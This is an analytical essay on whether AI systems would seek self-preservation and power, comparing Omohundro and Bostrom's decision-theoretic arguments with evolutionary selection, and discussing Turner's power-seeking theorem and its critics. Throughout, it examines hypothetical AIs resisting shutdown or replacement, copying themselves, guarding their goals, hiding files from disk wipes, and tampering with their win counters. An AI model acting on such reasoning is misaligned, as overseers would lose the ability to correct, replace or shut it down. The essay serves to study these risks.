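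Suppose a woman prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. If she starts in Palo Alto, she will drive to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto, where she will be no better off and have less petrol. No utility function fits her preferences, because it would have to give Palo Alto a lower number than San Francisco, San Francisco a lower number than Berkeley, and Berkeley a lower number than Palo Alto.

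Inconsistent beliefs can also be costly. A man who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance of no rain will pay 60 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 60 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. He loses 20 pence whether or not it rains.

Omohundro relied on the expected utility theorem, which John von Neumann and later economists and statisticians developed from the 1940s on. He took it to show that a system without these kinds of vulnerabilities must act as if it were maximising expected utility. He therefore expected self-improving systems to act more like this as they removed their weaknesses, including those that no rival had yet exploited.

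The process does not determine what the system will want. The woman would stop circling and settle in Berkeley if she no longer preferred Palo Alto to it, or in Palo Alto if she no longer preferred San Francisco to it.

Bostrom doubts that agents have a general reason to remove every inconsistency. An agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and correcting them takes effort. Omohundro partly allowed for this by saying that a system would remove its irrationalities if doing so did not take too many resources.

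The theorem also requires the agent to be able to compare every pair of outcomes. Omohundro thought this reasonable, because a system might have to choose between any two. But people can choose without a preference. A woman with job offers in Lima and Oslo may take one although she ranks neither above the other, and a slightly higher salary in Oslo might not make her prefer it. No single utility function describes her, yet she need not lose anything, as long as she never swaps a job for one plainly worse than another she has given up.

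In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales sets out a version of the argument in which advanced AI systems behave as if they maximise expected utility. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) doubts that optimisation would remove every other kind of agent.

The predictions about survival and resources don't depend on the theorem. The woman who can't rank Lima and Oslo still has a reason to stay alive, because she can't take either job if she is dead. The predictions hold if a system prefers most of the futures in which it can act to those in which it can't.

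The system may not need preferences in the sense that people have them, either. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, writes about the goals and fears of AI systems, but says that readers can take this language as metaphor without weakening his arguments. His arguments depend on a system being able to carry out complex courses of action to maximise its objective function. A machine with only as-if goals could still make plans, which the bacterium can't do.

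### What the machine can foresee

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University website, objects that a program's goal has no meaning outside the search space for which people defined it. A chess engine searches through sequences of legal moves. Stopping someone from unplugging the computer is not a legal move, so the engine will never consider it, even on a faster computer.

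This is correct about chess engines, but Omohundro's robot chooses among actions in the physical world. In his 2008 talk, he assumed that a system has at least some ability to predict the effects of its actions and reason about them. Only some systems meet this condition. A program that books travel through a web browser falls somewhere between the engine and the robot. It can't monitor its own power supply, but it might read an email saying that its owner will close its account at noon.

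### When being off is worse

Some goals give a system no reason to stay on after a certain point. Omohundro once proposed a utility function that included a goal of shutting down after a set time. According to Bayesian Investor Blog (2008), Carl Shulman, who later wrote a paper on Omohundro's drives, found a flaw involving a small chance that the laws of physics are not what they appear to be. Omohundro said the flaw was part of why he largely stopped trying to build intelligent software.

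Suppose the system would lose 100 units of utility by missing its deadline, but it assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to physics allowing it to gain a trillion units by staying on. The expected gain is 1,000 units, so it stays on. If utility were capped at 1,000 units, the same chance would be worth at most a millionth of a unit, and the system would not take this particular gamble.

A system that keeps running can also do worse by its present standards if its goals change. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books until an arsonist changes its goal to burning them. He expected agents to guard their utility functions and keep copies of them in safe places. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a program can move to another machine or make exact copies of itself. For example, a chess program might accept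 deletion if a copy with the same goal would go on winning games.

Omohundro allowed for a few exceptions, one of which he credited to Shulman. An agent in a conflict might adopt a new final goal of taking revenge on anyone who harms it, even at a cost to itself, and then show this goal to its rivals to deter them. People also change their goals for reasons unrelated to threats. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, knowing that she will come to value the child for its own sake. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) lists the messiness of human motivation among the theory's possible weaknesses.

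### Resources without rivals

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: preserving oneself, keeping the same final goals, improving one's own reasoning, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

The thesis does not require a population or heredity, since a single agent can work out that resources are useful without having inherited an appetite for them. It does not require competitors either. Bostrom argues that even a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals, could have reason to acquire resources without limit.

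Bostrom argues that such an agent could use more resources than it needs to run its own mind, for example for backups, defences and faster computers. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use material from elsewhere to protect the planet and to calculate better ways of using it. Self-reproducing spacecraft would let the agent obtain this material using few of its own resources, because it would need only one successful launch and the spacecraft would build the rest.

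An impatient agent would have the same reason to keep sending out spacecraft. Suppose it values everything half as much for each century of delay, and each further spacecraft uses one unit of resources and brings back three. Ten centuries from now, the resources used and the resources gained will both count for about a thousandth as much as they do today, so the gain will still be worth three times what was used.

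Bostrom also considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it might repeatedly check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less expected utility than the last, but an expected-utility maximiser will continue if checking uses nothing it values. An upper limit on utility doesn't prevent this, since each check can still bring the agent's expected utility closer to the limit. The agent will stop if it values the resources used by another check more than the expected gain. For example, it will stop if the check would raise the chance of success by one in a million but use resources worth one hundred-thousandth as much to it as success.

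The premise about resources is therefore most secure when resources are easy to get. Bostrom says that agents without easy ways to gather or use resources may find gathering more not worth the effort. The same may be true of an agent whose rivals have already taken everything within reach. He adds that we don't fully understand how uncertainty about powerful rivals would change an agent's reasons. Competition makes machines acquisitive in the selection argument, but it makes Bostrom's prediction less certain.

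### The power-seeking theorem

In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to express as a theorem the idea that most goals favour staying switched on. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains the theorem and criticises what others infer from it.

The model is a set of states, such as positions in a maze, with rules for which states an agent can reach from each one. Each state has a fixed reward, which the agent gets every time it is there, and later rewards count for less. Being off is a state the agent can't leave.

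Suppose an agent can either switch off or enter a room with two states, and once inside can stay in either state or move between them. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. In two of them the off state has the reward of 3, so the agent does best to switch off. In the other four, a state in the room has it, so an agent that cares enough about later rewards does best to enter. Staying on is therefore best under two thirds of the assignments. If the room had nine states, the agent could move freely among them and all ten rewards were different, the share would be nine tenths.

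Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, roughly, as the reward an agent could expect from then on if it acted as well as possible, averaged over the goals it might have. In the example, the off state has a power of 2, the average reward. For a very patient agent, the room has a power of about 2.67, because its better state gives a reward of 3 in four of the six assignments and 2 in the other two.

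Turner and colleagues proved a general result about choosing between two actions that lead to separate regions. If one region contains a copy of the other, meaning the same pattern of options with different labels, it offers at least as many options. In that case, whatever the initial rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the states favour the action leading to the region containing the copy as favour the other action.

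The theorem assumes finitely many states, rewards that depend on the state and add up over time, and an agent that acts optimally. The model does not include training. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources to the detriment of other agents.

Thorstad objects to the counting method. He imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 98 states and the room has two, 98 per cent of the ways to give each state a different reward put the highest one in Dreamland. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would tend to go there, and designers would have an easy way to make them safe.

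A defender of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and the next. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it implies that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will prefer. This is a serious objection to reading the proportions as probabilities, because they depend on how finely the modeler divides up the world.

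Tarsney argues, without counting states, that an agent has more options if it stays on. An agent that is off can have no further effect on the world, while one that stays on can produce much the same future by doing nothing, or do something else. He proves that when one set of options contains another in this way, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the larger set. He admits that this idealises the situation, since leaving a machine on and doing nothing may not have quite the same results as switching it off. For example, the owner might stay up all night to watch it.

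In "Instrumental Divergence", Dmitri Gallow warns that some claims about power are true only by definition. If power means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is obviously useful. Tarsney quotes this warning and replies that his own results are simple but informative, because they show that agents may give something up or take a risk to gain power. The chess robot, for instance, gives up ten games for a nine-in-ten chance of staying on.

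In real choices, the options one action leaves open rarely include all those another leaves open, because each action closes off something the other would allow. An action that leaves more options may therefore not be more attractive. Suppose one path gives an agent a 1/2 chance of outcome A, a 1/3 chance of B and a 1/6 chance of C. A second path lets it choose between two gambles, with chances for A, B and C of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 in one and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 in the other. An agent that prefers A to B will take the first path, and an agent that prefers B to A will take the second. If we know nothing about the agent's goals, it is equally likely to take either path.

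Tarsney concludes that no general measure of power can rank all the options an agent might face. He thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

### From having a reason to acting on it

Thorstad points out that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims: that certain things would help with most goals, and that most agents will pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He adds that an argument for catastrophe must also show that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is much further than most people would want to go.

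The theorem does not show this, because an agent can use power in Turner's sense to help people. Thorstad also reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

Omohundro could accept the bank example, because Thorstad's other values counteract his reason to take the money. The disagreement is then about whether machines will have values that counteract their reasons to acquire resources.

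Thorstad thinks that counting possible values has little bearing on this question. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could in principle have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Most ways of shuffling the values he places on these outcomes would make him a criminal, but that doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out decent, because his upbringing and capacity to learn made some values much more likely than others. Thorstad expects the same of capable machines that people train reasonably well.

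Training can still go wrong. Thorstad discusses an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys, but that also came to value collecting the keys. When keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. He thinks capable systems with broad training are less likely to make such mistakes. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it said it would not give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is evidence that the model can recognise the right answer, but only weak evidence of what it would do if it were pursuing a goal with real tools.

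Tarsney thinks that if most goals give an agent reason to seek power, we should not be extremely confident that training has removed this tendency from a new agent we have not yet released. But he says it is unclear whether reliably removing such tendencies will be difficult, and he does not defend the whole argument for catastrophe.

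## Where the two arguments predict different behaviour

Either argument can explain why a robot blocks its owner's hand from reaching the plug. The robot may come from a line of designs that stayed in use because they stopped their owners from switching them off, or it may have worked out what it would lose by being off. We can't tell which explanation is right from one such incident, so we need situations in which the two arguments predict different behaviour.

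### Firms that survive and firms that calculate

Economists have had the same difficulty with firms, which they usually assume maximise profit. Armen Alchian thought that managers know too little about the future to do this, and that economists could often manage without the assumption. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon everyone still driving is on that road, and an onlooker might admire their foresight although they were merely lucky. If someone then moves the petrol to another road, the traffic will appear there instead, though no driver has changed route.

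Profit works like the petrol. Only firms that make a profit survive, whatever their managers were thinking. Alchian did not deny that managers plan, but argued that "individual motivation and foresight, while sufficient, are not necessary."

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman used a similar idea to defend the usual assumption that firms maximise their expected returns. He wrote that an expert billiard player makes his shots as if he knew the mathematics of angles, since otherwise he would not be an expert. Similarly, he argued, firms behave as if they were maximising their returns, because those that behave otherwise tend to lose money and close. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote his conclusion that natural selection "helps to validate the hypothesis". Some owners may really aim to maximise returns, but Friedman thought economists could make their predictions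 without knowing which owners do.

According to *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (2008), evolutionary economists credit Alchian's paper with reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of maximisation.

The two explanations predict different behaviour when conditions change. Suppose a region has 100 bakeries, half with one baker per oven and half with two, and wages rise until the second baker costs more than he brings in. If the owners calculate, every bakery will soon have one baker per oven. If they follow habit, the two-baker shops will stay as they are until they go bankrupt. If a fifth of those shops close each year, they will still make up about a quarter of the remaining bakeries after five years. Both explanations predict fewer bakers per oven in the end, but only the first predicts that individual owners will change their staffing.

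Long survival doesn't show that anyone planned it, either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. By the same reasoning, a program that has run for years on a forgotten server may have done nothing to keep itself running.

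### Adaptations and new dangers

Animals, like Alchian's travellers, can look foresighted while their surroundings stay the same. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, warned biologists against treating the "goal" of evolution as the goal of the organism. Selection shaped an animal's fears and appetites in its ancestors' surroundings, so its behaviour helps it reproduce only as far as its present surroundings resemble those.

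Tooby, an anthropologist, and Cosmides, a psychologist, later summed this up by calling organisms "adaptation-executers" instead of fitness-maximisers. A fitness-maximiser would work out, in each new situation, which action would leave the most copies of its genes. An adaptation-executer does whatever its inherited mechanisms lead it to do. A woman salts her eggs because she likes salt, not because she is trying to have more grandchildren. She probably likes it because people who liked it did better when it was hard to find. She still likes salt when there is plenty on the table, even if she would be healthier without it.

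A chess program executes instructions, but it also maximises, because its instructions make it compare the positions it could reach, including ones nobody has ever played. A hedgehog that rolls into a ball executes a behaviour without making any such comparison. Rolling up protects it from a fox but not from a car, and it will roll up in front of the car anyway, much as Omohundro's bird kept attacking the bumper.

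The arguments therefore make different predictions about unfamiliar threats. Suppose the operators of a data centre have always removed programs by sending a shutdown command, and programs that ignored the command have left more copies. The operators then start wiping disks overnight. Past selection has not prepared the programs for this, so wiping will remove them until some variant happens to store a copy elsewhere. A program that plans could read a notice of the change and move its files before the first wipe.

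This contrast has limits on both sides. Tooby and Cosmides argue that even human planning depends on the past, because we sort new situations into kinds our ancestors met, partly through our emotions. A planner without this history protects itself only from dangers it can foresee, so it too will lose its files if it misreads the notice.

### Replacement by a better player

We can test whether a machine wants survival for its own sake by giving it a good reason to stop running. Suppose a chess robot would win 100 more games, but its owner has room for only one robot and wants to replace it with a successor that would win 130.

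A robot whose goal is for games to be won will accept replacement and has a reason to help the owner install its successor, because 130 games will be won if it goes and 100 if it stays. It might hesitate if the successor could be faulty. If a faulty successor would win no games, the robot should agree when it thinks the chance of a sound one is more than 100/130, or about 77 per cent.

A robot that wants to win games itself will refuse to be replaced, because its successor's wins do not count toward that goal. It would win 100 games if it stayed and none if it were replaced, so even a small chance of blocking the owner is worth taking unless resistance would damage something else it values.

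These two robots differ only in whose wins they count, and Omohundro's descriptions of his robot don't always make clear whose it counts. In his 2007 talk he suggested the number of games "it wins" as the utility function. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on his company's website, the utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players, and a future in which the robot is off has very low utility because it can't play or win. That follows if the robot counts only its own games, but if it counts everyone's, the value of a future without it depends on who plays in its place.

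Now suppose the robot comes from a lineage that selection has shaped for persistence. Over many generations, owners tried to replace their robots, and the ones that resisted stayed in use and served as patterns for new ones. This robot would resist a successor that would win 130 games or one that would win 1,300, because the number of wins doesn't affect its behaviour.

So far, the robot that inherited its resistance from a persistent lineage and the robot that wants only to win games itself behave alike. They would behave differently if the chess authorities banned robots from all games for ever. The robot that wants only to win would then have no reason to stay on and would let its owner unplug it, while the robot from the persistent lineage would still resist.

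But selection doesn't always produce such resistance. A robot that gives way to a new machine of the same design may help that design spread, as the camouflaged moths may have helped their relatives by dying early.

### When to stop making copies

Omohundro's chess-playing robot tries to break into other machines and make copies of itself. It does this because more copies can win more games, so it has a reason to stop when further copies wouldn't help it win.

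Suppose a robot running alone wins 100 games a year, but it shares one electricity supply with its copies, and each robot wins ten fewer games for every other one that is running. Two robots win 90 games each, or 180 in total. Five win 300 in total, six also win 300, and seven win only 280. A robot that wants the total to be as high as possible gains nothing from a sixth robot and loses from a seventh, so it will stop at five. If the robot wants to win games itself and doesn't count its copies as itself, it won't make even one copy, since it would then win ten fewer games a year.

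Selection leads to a different result if the number of copies depends on electricity and not on winning. A variant that stops at five will share the supply with variants that keep copying themselves, and the ones that keep copying will become more common for as long as there is power to run another machine. They will spread even though ten copies win only ten games each, for the same total of 100 that one robot won alone, and eleven copies win nothing.

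Selection can spread copying without giving any of these machines a desire for copies. They may copy whenever they find free memory, much as the woman reaches for the salt. Copying spreads in the population because of its effect on the number of copies, whereas the planner copies because of the effect on the number of games.

### Keeping the same goals

A planner has a reason to protect its present goal, which is why Omohundro expected such systems to keep locked copies of theirs.

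Selection does not protect goals in this way. Suppose one in every hundred copies of a robot comes out with a different goal, and the goal doesn't affect how many copies a robot leaves. After 100 generations, only about 37 per cent of the robots will still have the original goal (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Robots that plan could check each new copy against the locked original. If they correct 99 out of every 100 changes, about 99 per cent will still have the original goal after 100 generations.

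If the goal does affect copying, selection may keep it or replace it. Suppose a copying error produces a robot that wants to win at draughts, and its program takes less memory, so more copies fit on each machine. The draughts players will become more common, even though every chess player would have rejected the change if it could. If the chess players leave more copies instead, selection will remove the draughts players without any robot comparing the two goals.

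Alchian saw a similar process in business. Managers copy successful firms imperfectly, and sometimes a mistake is an improvement. A baker who tries to copy a rival's recipe exactly but misremembers it may end up with better bread, and others will then copy her.

Under natural selection, a lineage can keep surviving and copying itself while its members' goals change completely. By contrast, we should expect a planner to preserve its goals even if it is itself replaced, as Bostrom expected of software agents.

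### A machine with no competitors

Suppose an ornithologist leaves a robot on an uninhabited island to count seabirds for twenty years. Droppings gradually cover its solar panel. The robot is the only one on the island, and it can't copy itself.

A robot that plans and wants an accurate count will clean its solar panel, because otherwise it will run out of power and stop counting. It has this reason even if it has no rivals. Bostrom similarly argues that even a singleton, an agent without rivals, could have reason to gather resources.

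Selection can't act on the island, because there is only one robot and it leaves no descendants. If the ornithologist built it from scratch and never thought about droppings, the selection argument gives no reason to expect it to clean anything. But it might be the last of a line of robots that competed on crowded cliffs, where those with dirty panels failed and engineers modelled new ones on the rest. It would then clean the panel out of inherited habit, as an adaptation-executer, even though the competition has ended.

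The habit of cleaning panels could fade if the island robots did reproduce. Over many generations, birds that settle on islands without predators have often lost the ability to fly, since wings take energy to grow. If power were so plentiful that a dirty panel made no difference, robots that saved effort by not cleaning could leave as many copies as the others, or more.

Competition also sets only a relative standard. Alchian compared it to a race, in which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". If half the robots on the cliffs clean their panels once a year and the rest never do, selection favours cleaning once a year, even if once a week would be far better. It can favour weekly cleaning only after some robot has tried it, whereas a planner might work out the best interval before its panel got dirty.

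### Betting with the odds in your favour

With some goals, a planner should take risks that selection would weed out, even though the planner has so far looked more careful than the product of selection. Suppose a gambler can bet as often as she likes on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a winning bet earns her a profit equal to her stake.

Suppose a gambler has a 60 per cent chance of doubling her stake in each round and a 40 per cent chance of losing it. If she wants the highest expected wealth, she should stake everything every time, which multiplies her expected wealth by 1.2 per round. Starting with £100, she has an expected wealth of about £619 after ten rounds, but she has a 0.6 per cent chance of having £102,400 and a 99.4 per cent chance of having nothing. The more rounds she plans to play, the closer she comes to certain ruin, even though staking everything has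 the highest expected value at each step.

If instead she stakes a fraction f of her money each round, a win multiplies it by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. Over many rounds she will win about 60 per cent of the time, so the typical growth factor per round is

(1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4

Her money grows fastest when f, the fraction she stakes, is 0.2. In general, for bets at even odds, growth is fastest when f is twice the chance of winning minus one. Staking 20 per cent makes her money grow by about 2 per cent a round, and staking 10 per cent by about 1.5 per cent. If she stakes 40 per cent, her money shrinks slightly, although every bet is in her favour.

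In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out this kind of betting for a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable communication channel. He showed that with fair odds, the highest growth rate she can reach equals the rate at which the channel transmits information. For the coin, the calculation is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of her money counts equally. *The Kelly Criterion* gives the example of a player with $100 and 300 rounds to play. She will win $60 on average if she bets $1 each time, but will typically finish with about $42,000 if she stakes 20 per cent of her money each time.

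Suppose many robots bet on the same sequence of tosses. Each stakes a fixed fraction of its money every round and can run only while it has money left. Those that stake everything will go broke within a few rounds. After 1,000 rounds, a robot that stakes 20 per cent will typically have about 160 times as much as one that stakes 10 per cent. Selection by wealth therefore favours staking 20 per cent, whether a robot wants the money for chess tournaments or for paperclips.

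For a robot that plans, the best stake depends on its goal. A robot that values every pound equally, and cares only about its wealth after the tenth round, will stake everything even though this will almost certainly ruin it. Another robot might need £101 for a repair and have no other use for money. If it starts with £100, it should bet £1 at a time and stop when it has £101, which it will almost certainly reach. The decision-theoretic argument implies that money is useful to both robots, but not that both will protect it.

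In 1992 the Cornell economists Blume and Easley found something similar for traders in a market, where prices depend on what everybody buys. A trader whose rule gives the highest expected growth in her share of the wealth will eventually own all of it. One such rule is to save at least as large a fraction of her wealth as anybody else and divide the savings according to the true probabilities of each outcome. Rational traders with other attitudes to risk can lose everything to traders who follow irrational rules. Under a related rule in *Dreamtime Finance*, an investor who expects land to make up 30 per cent of the world's wealth in the distant future keeps 30 per cent of her investments in land today, whatever land costs.

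But selection can favour recklessness in individuals when they take their risks separately. In the coin example, all the robots face the same toss. Suppose instead that a type has a million members, and each stakes everything it has on its own toss. About 600,000 win, and each uses its gains to build a second machine of the same type, so the type now has 1.2 million members. It grows by 20 per cent a round, against an average of 4 per cent for a type whose members stake a fifth of what they have.

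Blume and Easley also report that attitudes to risk make no difference to survival if the economy's total output stays within fixed limits and traders can buy and sell a claim on every possible event. The survivors are then the traders with the best combination of patience and accurate beliefs. This doesn't contradict the case of the betting robots, which can't choose how much to save and can't trade risks with each other. So we can't predict a machine's attitude to risk just from knowing that selection has acted on it.

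The same research undermines part of Friedman's defence. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) showed that an entrepreneur who maximises the expected total of dividends, counting later dividends for less, is sure to fail eventually. Her policy caps the earnings the firm keeps in reserve. If the cap is £5 million and a bad year costs £1 million, six bad years in a row will bankrupt the firm, and if good and bad years come at random, such a run will happen sooner or later. An owner may rationally prefer this, since money paid out early is worth more to her than a firm that lasts. But a market that has run for long enough will contain firms that kept more in reserve.

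*On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) gives an example in which some players inherit a strategy that is never the fittest against any population. Players who always choose the best reply to the previous round's population still fail to drive them out. So selection doesn't always produce agents that behave as good planners would.

### Controlling copies or designing goals

Someone worried about the selection argument would try to control which machines people copy. Alchian's economist could change the traffic by moving the petrol, without persuading any driver. Similarly, the owner of a fleet of robots can build new ones only from a checked original, so that changes never accumulate, or keep only the designs that switch off when asked, without knowing the robots' goals.

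These measures don't address the decision-theoretic argument. Even if there is only one chess robot, and nobody will ever copy it or build a rival, it can't win its remaining games if it is switched off. To remove its reason to resist, the designer has to change its goal, for example by making its successor's wins count too. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro called the choice of utility function the critical issue and compared it to making a wish to a genie, because we may get exactly what we ask for. He suggested building limits on resource use into the goals, but thought a system would still have an incentive to acquire more.

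*Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, published by Human Progress, objects that instrumental convergence compares AI too closely with evolved organisms. It says that properly designed AI systems will have conditional goals under outside control, and so need not develop ambitions to survive. The objection to the comparison with organisms, like Zador and LeCun's objection, doesn't count against the decision-theoretic argument. But the proposed remedy is the right kind for a robot that plans, although whether designers can achieve it is a separate question.

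A well-designed goal isn't enough if copies vary and compete. Suppose a designer gives every robot the goal of switching off on request, but one robot in a thousand has lost it through a copying error. If being harder to switch off gives its type the same advantage that the poison-avoiding bacteria had, about 93 per cent of the robots will resist being switched off after 100 generations. An owner who copies planning robots in large numbers therefore has to choose their goal carefully and check that the copies still have it.

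## What early writers on AI risk said about evolution

The reason a writer gave for predicting that machines would protect themselves matters, because different reasons call for different precautions, such as controlling which robots people copy or giving a robot a safe goal. Omohundro (2016) reported that some critics accused him of "anthropomorphizing", while others told him that his reasoning applied only to evolved systems. Both complaints imply that he assumed machines would share a habit that natural selection had given animals.

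Omohundro's talks and papers need the closest reading, because Bostrom and many later writers built on them. To check whether his argument depends on evolution, we can find the reason he gave for the machine's behaviour and ask whether it would still hold if he had never mentioned evolution. Hans Moravec, Vernor Vinge and Kevin Warwick had predicted before him that machines would surpass us, but they may have had other reasons, so we can't assume that what we find about Omohundro applies to them.

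### The bird and the bumper

At the 2007 Singularity Summit, Omohundro described a bird that attacked its reflection in a bumper. He said its behavior pointed to "a fundamental difference between evolving systems, like animals, and self-improving systems". Evolution had prepared the bird only for situations its ancestors had met, whereas a self-improving system would look for its own weaknesses in advance.

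He likewise claimed that the many irrational behaviors researchers have described in humans always occur in situations that were rare during our evolution. "Always" is too strong. Selection can only spread variants that arise, so it also leaves faults in things that animals do every day. Our ancestors ate and breathed all their lives, yet the passages for food and air still cross in the human throat, and people choke.

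Omohundro's prediction that a chess robot will resist being unplugged rests on the robot's expected utility, so removing the bird example from his talk would not affect it. He used evolution only to show what the robot would not be like.

Omohundro also mentioned evolution in the talk as one way of making an AI. Von Neumann and his successors had started from axioms, rules that any rational agent was supposed to accept. Omohundro thought it hard to argue that an AI that had "evolved in some complicated way" would obey these rules. He therefore asked what a system would lose by breaking them, so that his argument would apply to systems however they were made.

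He applied his definition inconsistently in one place. A vulnerability, in his sense, wastes resources by the system's own standards, but he faulted the bird because it "wasn't producing more offspring", which is a measure of fitness. A woman who spends her evenings playing the piano instead of raising a fourth child isn't wasting them by her own standards, whatever the effect on her fitness.

Six months later Omohundro drew this distinction himself, in a talk on human morality. He contrasted an inside view of our values, which comes from personal experience, with an outside view, which includes evolutionary psychology. He thought the outside view was very important for understanding how we got our values, but called it a potentially dangerous mistake to identify with it. By this reasoning, a father who learns that selection explains his love for his daughter has no reason to start valuing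 copies of his genes instead.

### Evolution as a force for rationality

Omohundro repeated the contrast in his March 2008 talk on *The Basic AI Drives*. He said that economic rivals exploit each other's irrationalities, such as circular preferences. He thought that something similar happens between species, and that natural selection then tends to remove the irrational behaviour. "So both economics and evolution act to increase the rationality of agents," he concluded.

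Omohundro wrote that neither markets nor natural selection will correct a weakness until some rival takes advantage of it. For example, cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of reed warblers, which will feed a cuckoo chick as their own. Where there are many cuckoos, warblers that throw out odd-looking eggs raise more of their own young, so selection favours them. Where there are no cuckoos, a warbler that would accept any egg loses nothing. Omohundro expected a self-improving machine, by contrast, to consider every possible weakness, provided that removing them did not take too many resources.

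In this passage, evolution and self-improvement both push agents toward rationality. The two arguments are compatible but distinct, because Omohundro used evolution to explain how an agent might become rational, not why it would want to survive. Even if selection did produce a rational chess player, its reason for resisting being unplugged would still be that it would lose games.

Whether selection makes agents rational is less clear. It can favour some mistakes, for example if people who sincerely overrate themselves are better at persuading others to help them. Omohundro's prediction doesn't depend on selection making agents rational, because he expected machines to correct themselves.

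The written versions rely on economics. In the abstract of his 2007 paper, Omohundro derived the drives from von Neumann's work and did not mention evolution. In the introduction to the 2008 paper, he wrote that the robot would behave harmfully "because of the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems", not because anyone had programmed it to.

Some of the vocabulary could still mislead. In the 2007 abstract, Omohundro calls the drives "natural" and asks whether machines will behave as intended "even after many generations of self-improvement". Biologists associate generations with parents, offspring and rivals, but a single program that rewrites itself ten times goes through ten generations in Omohundro's sense without any of these. Selection contributes nothing to the change, which falls entirely in the second term of the Price equation, as it did with the phones whose screens engineers kept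 widening.

### Drives and pressures

Omohundro told his Summit audience that he called the tendencies drives because they are "analogous to human drives". He meant that a system can act against a drive if an explicit goal contradicts it, though at an economic cost. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he extended the comparison to animals.

The comparison is therefore about how strongly a drive governs behavior, not where it comes from. Hunger also differs from the robot's drives in how it responds to reasons. A patient told not to eat before an operation still feels hungry, even though she agrees with the instruction. If the chess robot learned that staying switched on would win no more games, it would have no remaining urge to do so.

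An evolved drive can also lead an animal to act against the survival and reproduction it normally serves. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro described rats that refused food and sex and instead pressed a button that stimulated wires in the pleasure centres of their brains. He thought a machine might do something similar if its designer gave it the wrong goal. If a robot's goal is the highest possible number in the register that counts its wins, it can raise the number without playing. If its goal is to win actual games, changing the register doesn't help.

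"Pressure" causes more trouble than "drive", because Omohundro used it for several different processes. At the Summit he said that:

- evolution puts pressure on animals to be rational;
- self-improving machines will feel "an internal desire and pressure" to develop nanotechnology, because they could build themselves better with it;
- economic pressure is turning physical things into virtual ones, a trend he did not like.

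Selection works on animals by removing some of them. The pressure on a machine is the gain it would forgo by doing nothing, and that pressure would exist even if the machine had no rivals. Either planning or selection could produce the trend towards virtual things. Shops might move online because their owners compare the costs, which is planning. But even if the owners never compared anything, selection would leave only online shops as those on the high street closed one by one.

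At one point he used "a tendency, a drive, an economic pressure" as three names for the same thing. A listener with a background in biology could easily take "pressure" to mean selection pressure, and a different word would have helped. But the surrounding sentences usually make clear which process he meant.

Omohundro used "mutation" differently from biologists, for whom mutations supply the differences on which selection works. In his 2008 example of the book-loving agent, "some mutation" could damage the agent's goal as the arsonist did, so the agent tries to prevent it.

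### One principle for programs and bodies

In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* in October 2007, a month after the Summit, Omohundro (2007) applied what he called the resource balance principle to both software and living bodies. This economic principle, which he had illustrated at the Summit with the heart and lungs, is to move resources between the parts of a system until no further change helps.

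Suppose two programs share 30 megabytes of memory. The first takes 100/*x* seconds to run if it has *x* megabytes, and the second takes 400/*y* seconds if it has *y*. If they have 15 megabytes each, they take 33.3 seconds in total. If the first has 10 and the second has 20, they take 30 seconds, the shortest possible total. With that split, one more megabyte would save either program between 0.9 and 1 second, so moving memory from one to the other would not reduce the total.

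Omohundro said that the principle gives us "a rational framework for understanding the choices that are made in biological systems". Nobody makes these choices, but the comparison is reasonable if we treat them as if someone did, because a variant with a better balance of organs may leave more offspring. However, selection then raises fitness rather than expected utility, and only if suitable variants appear. A programmer, by contrast, can move five megabytes in one step, even if every smaller change would make things worse.

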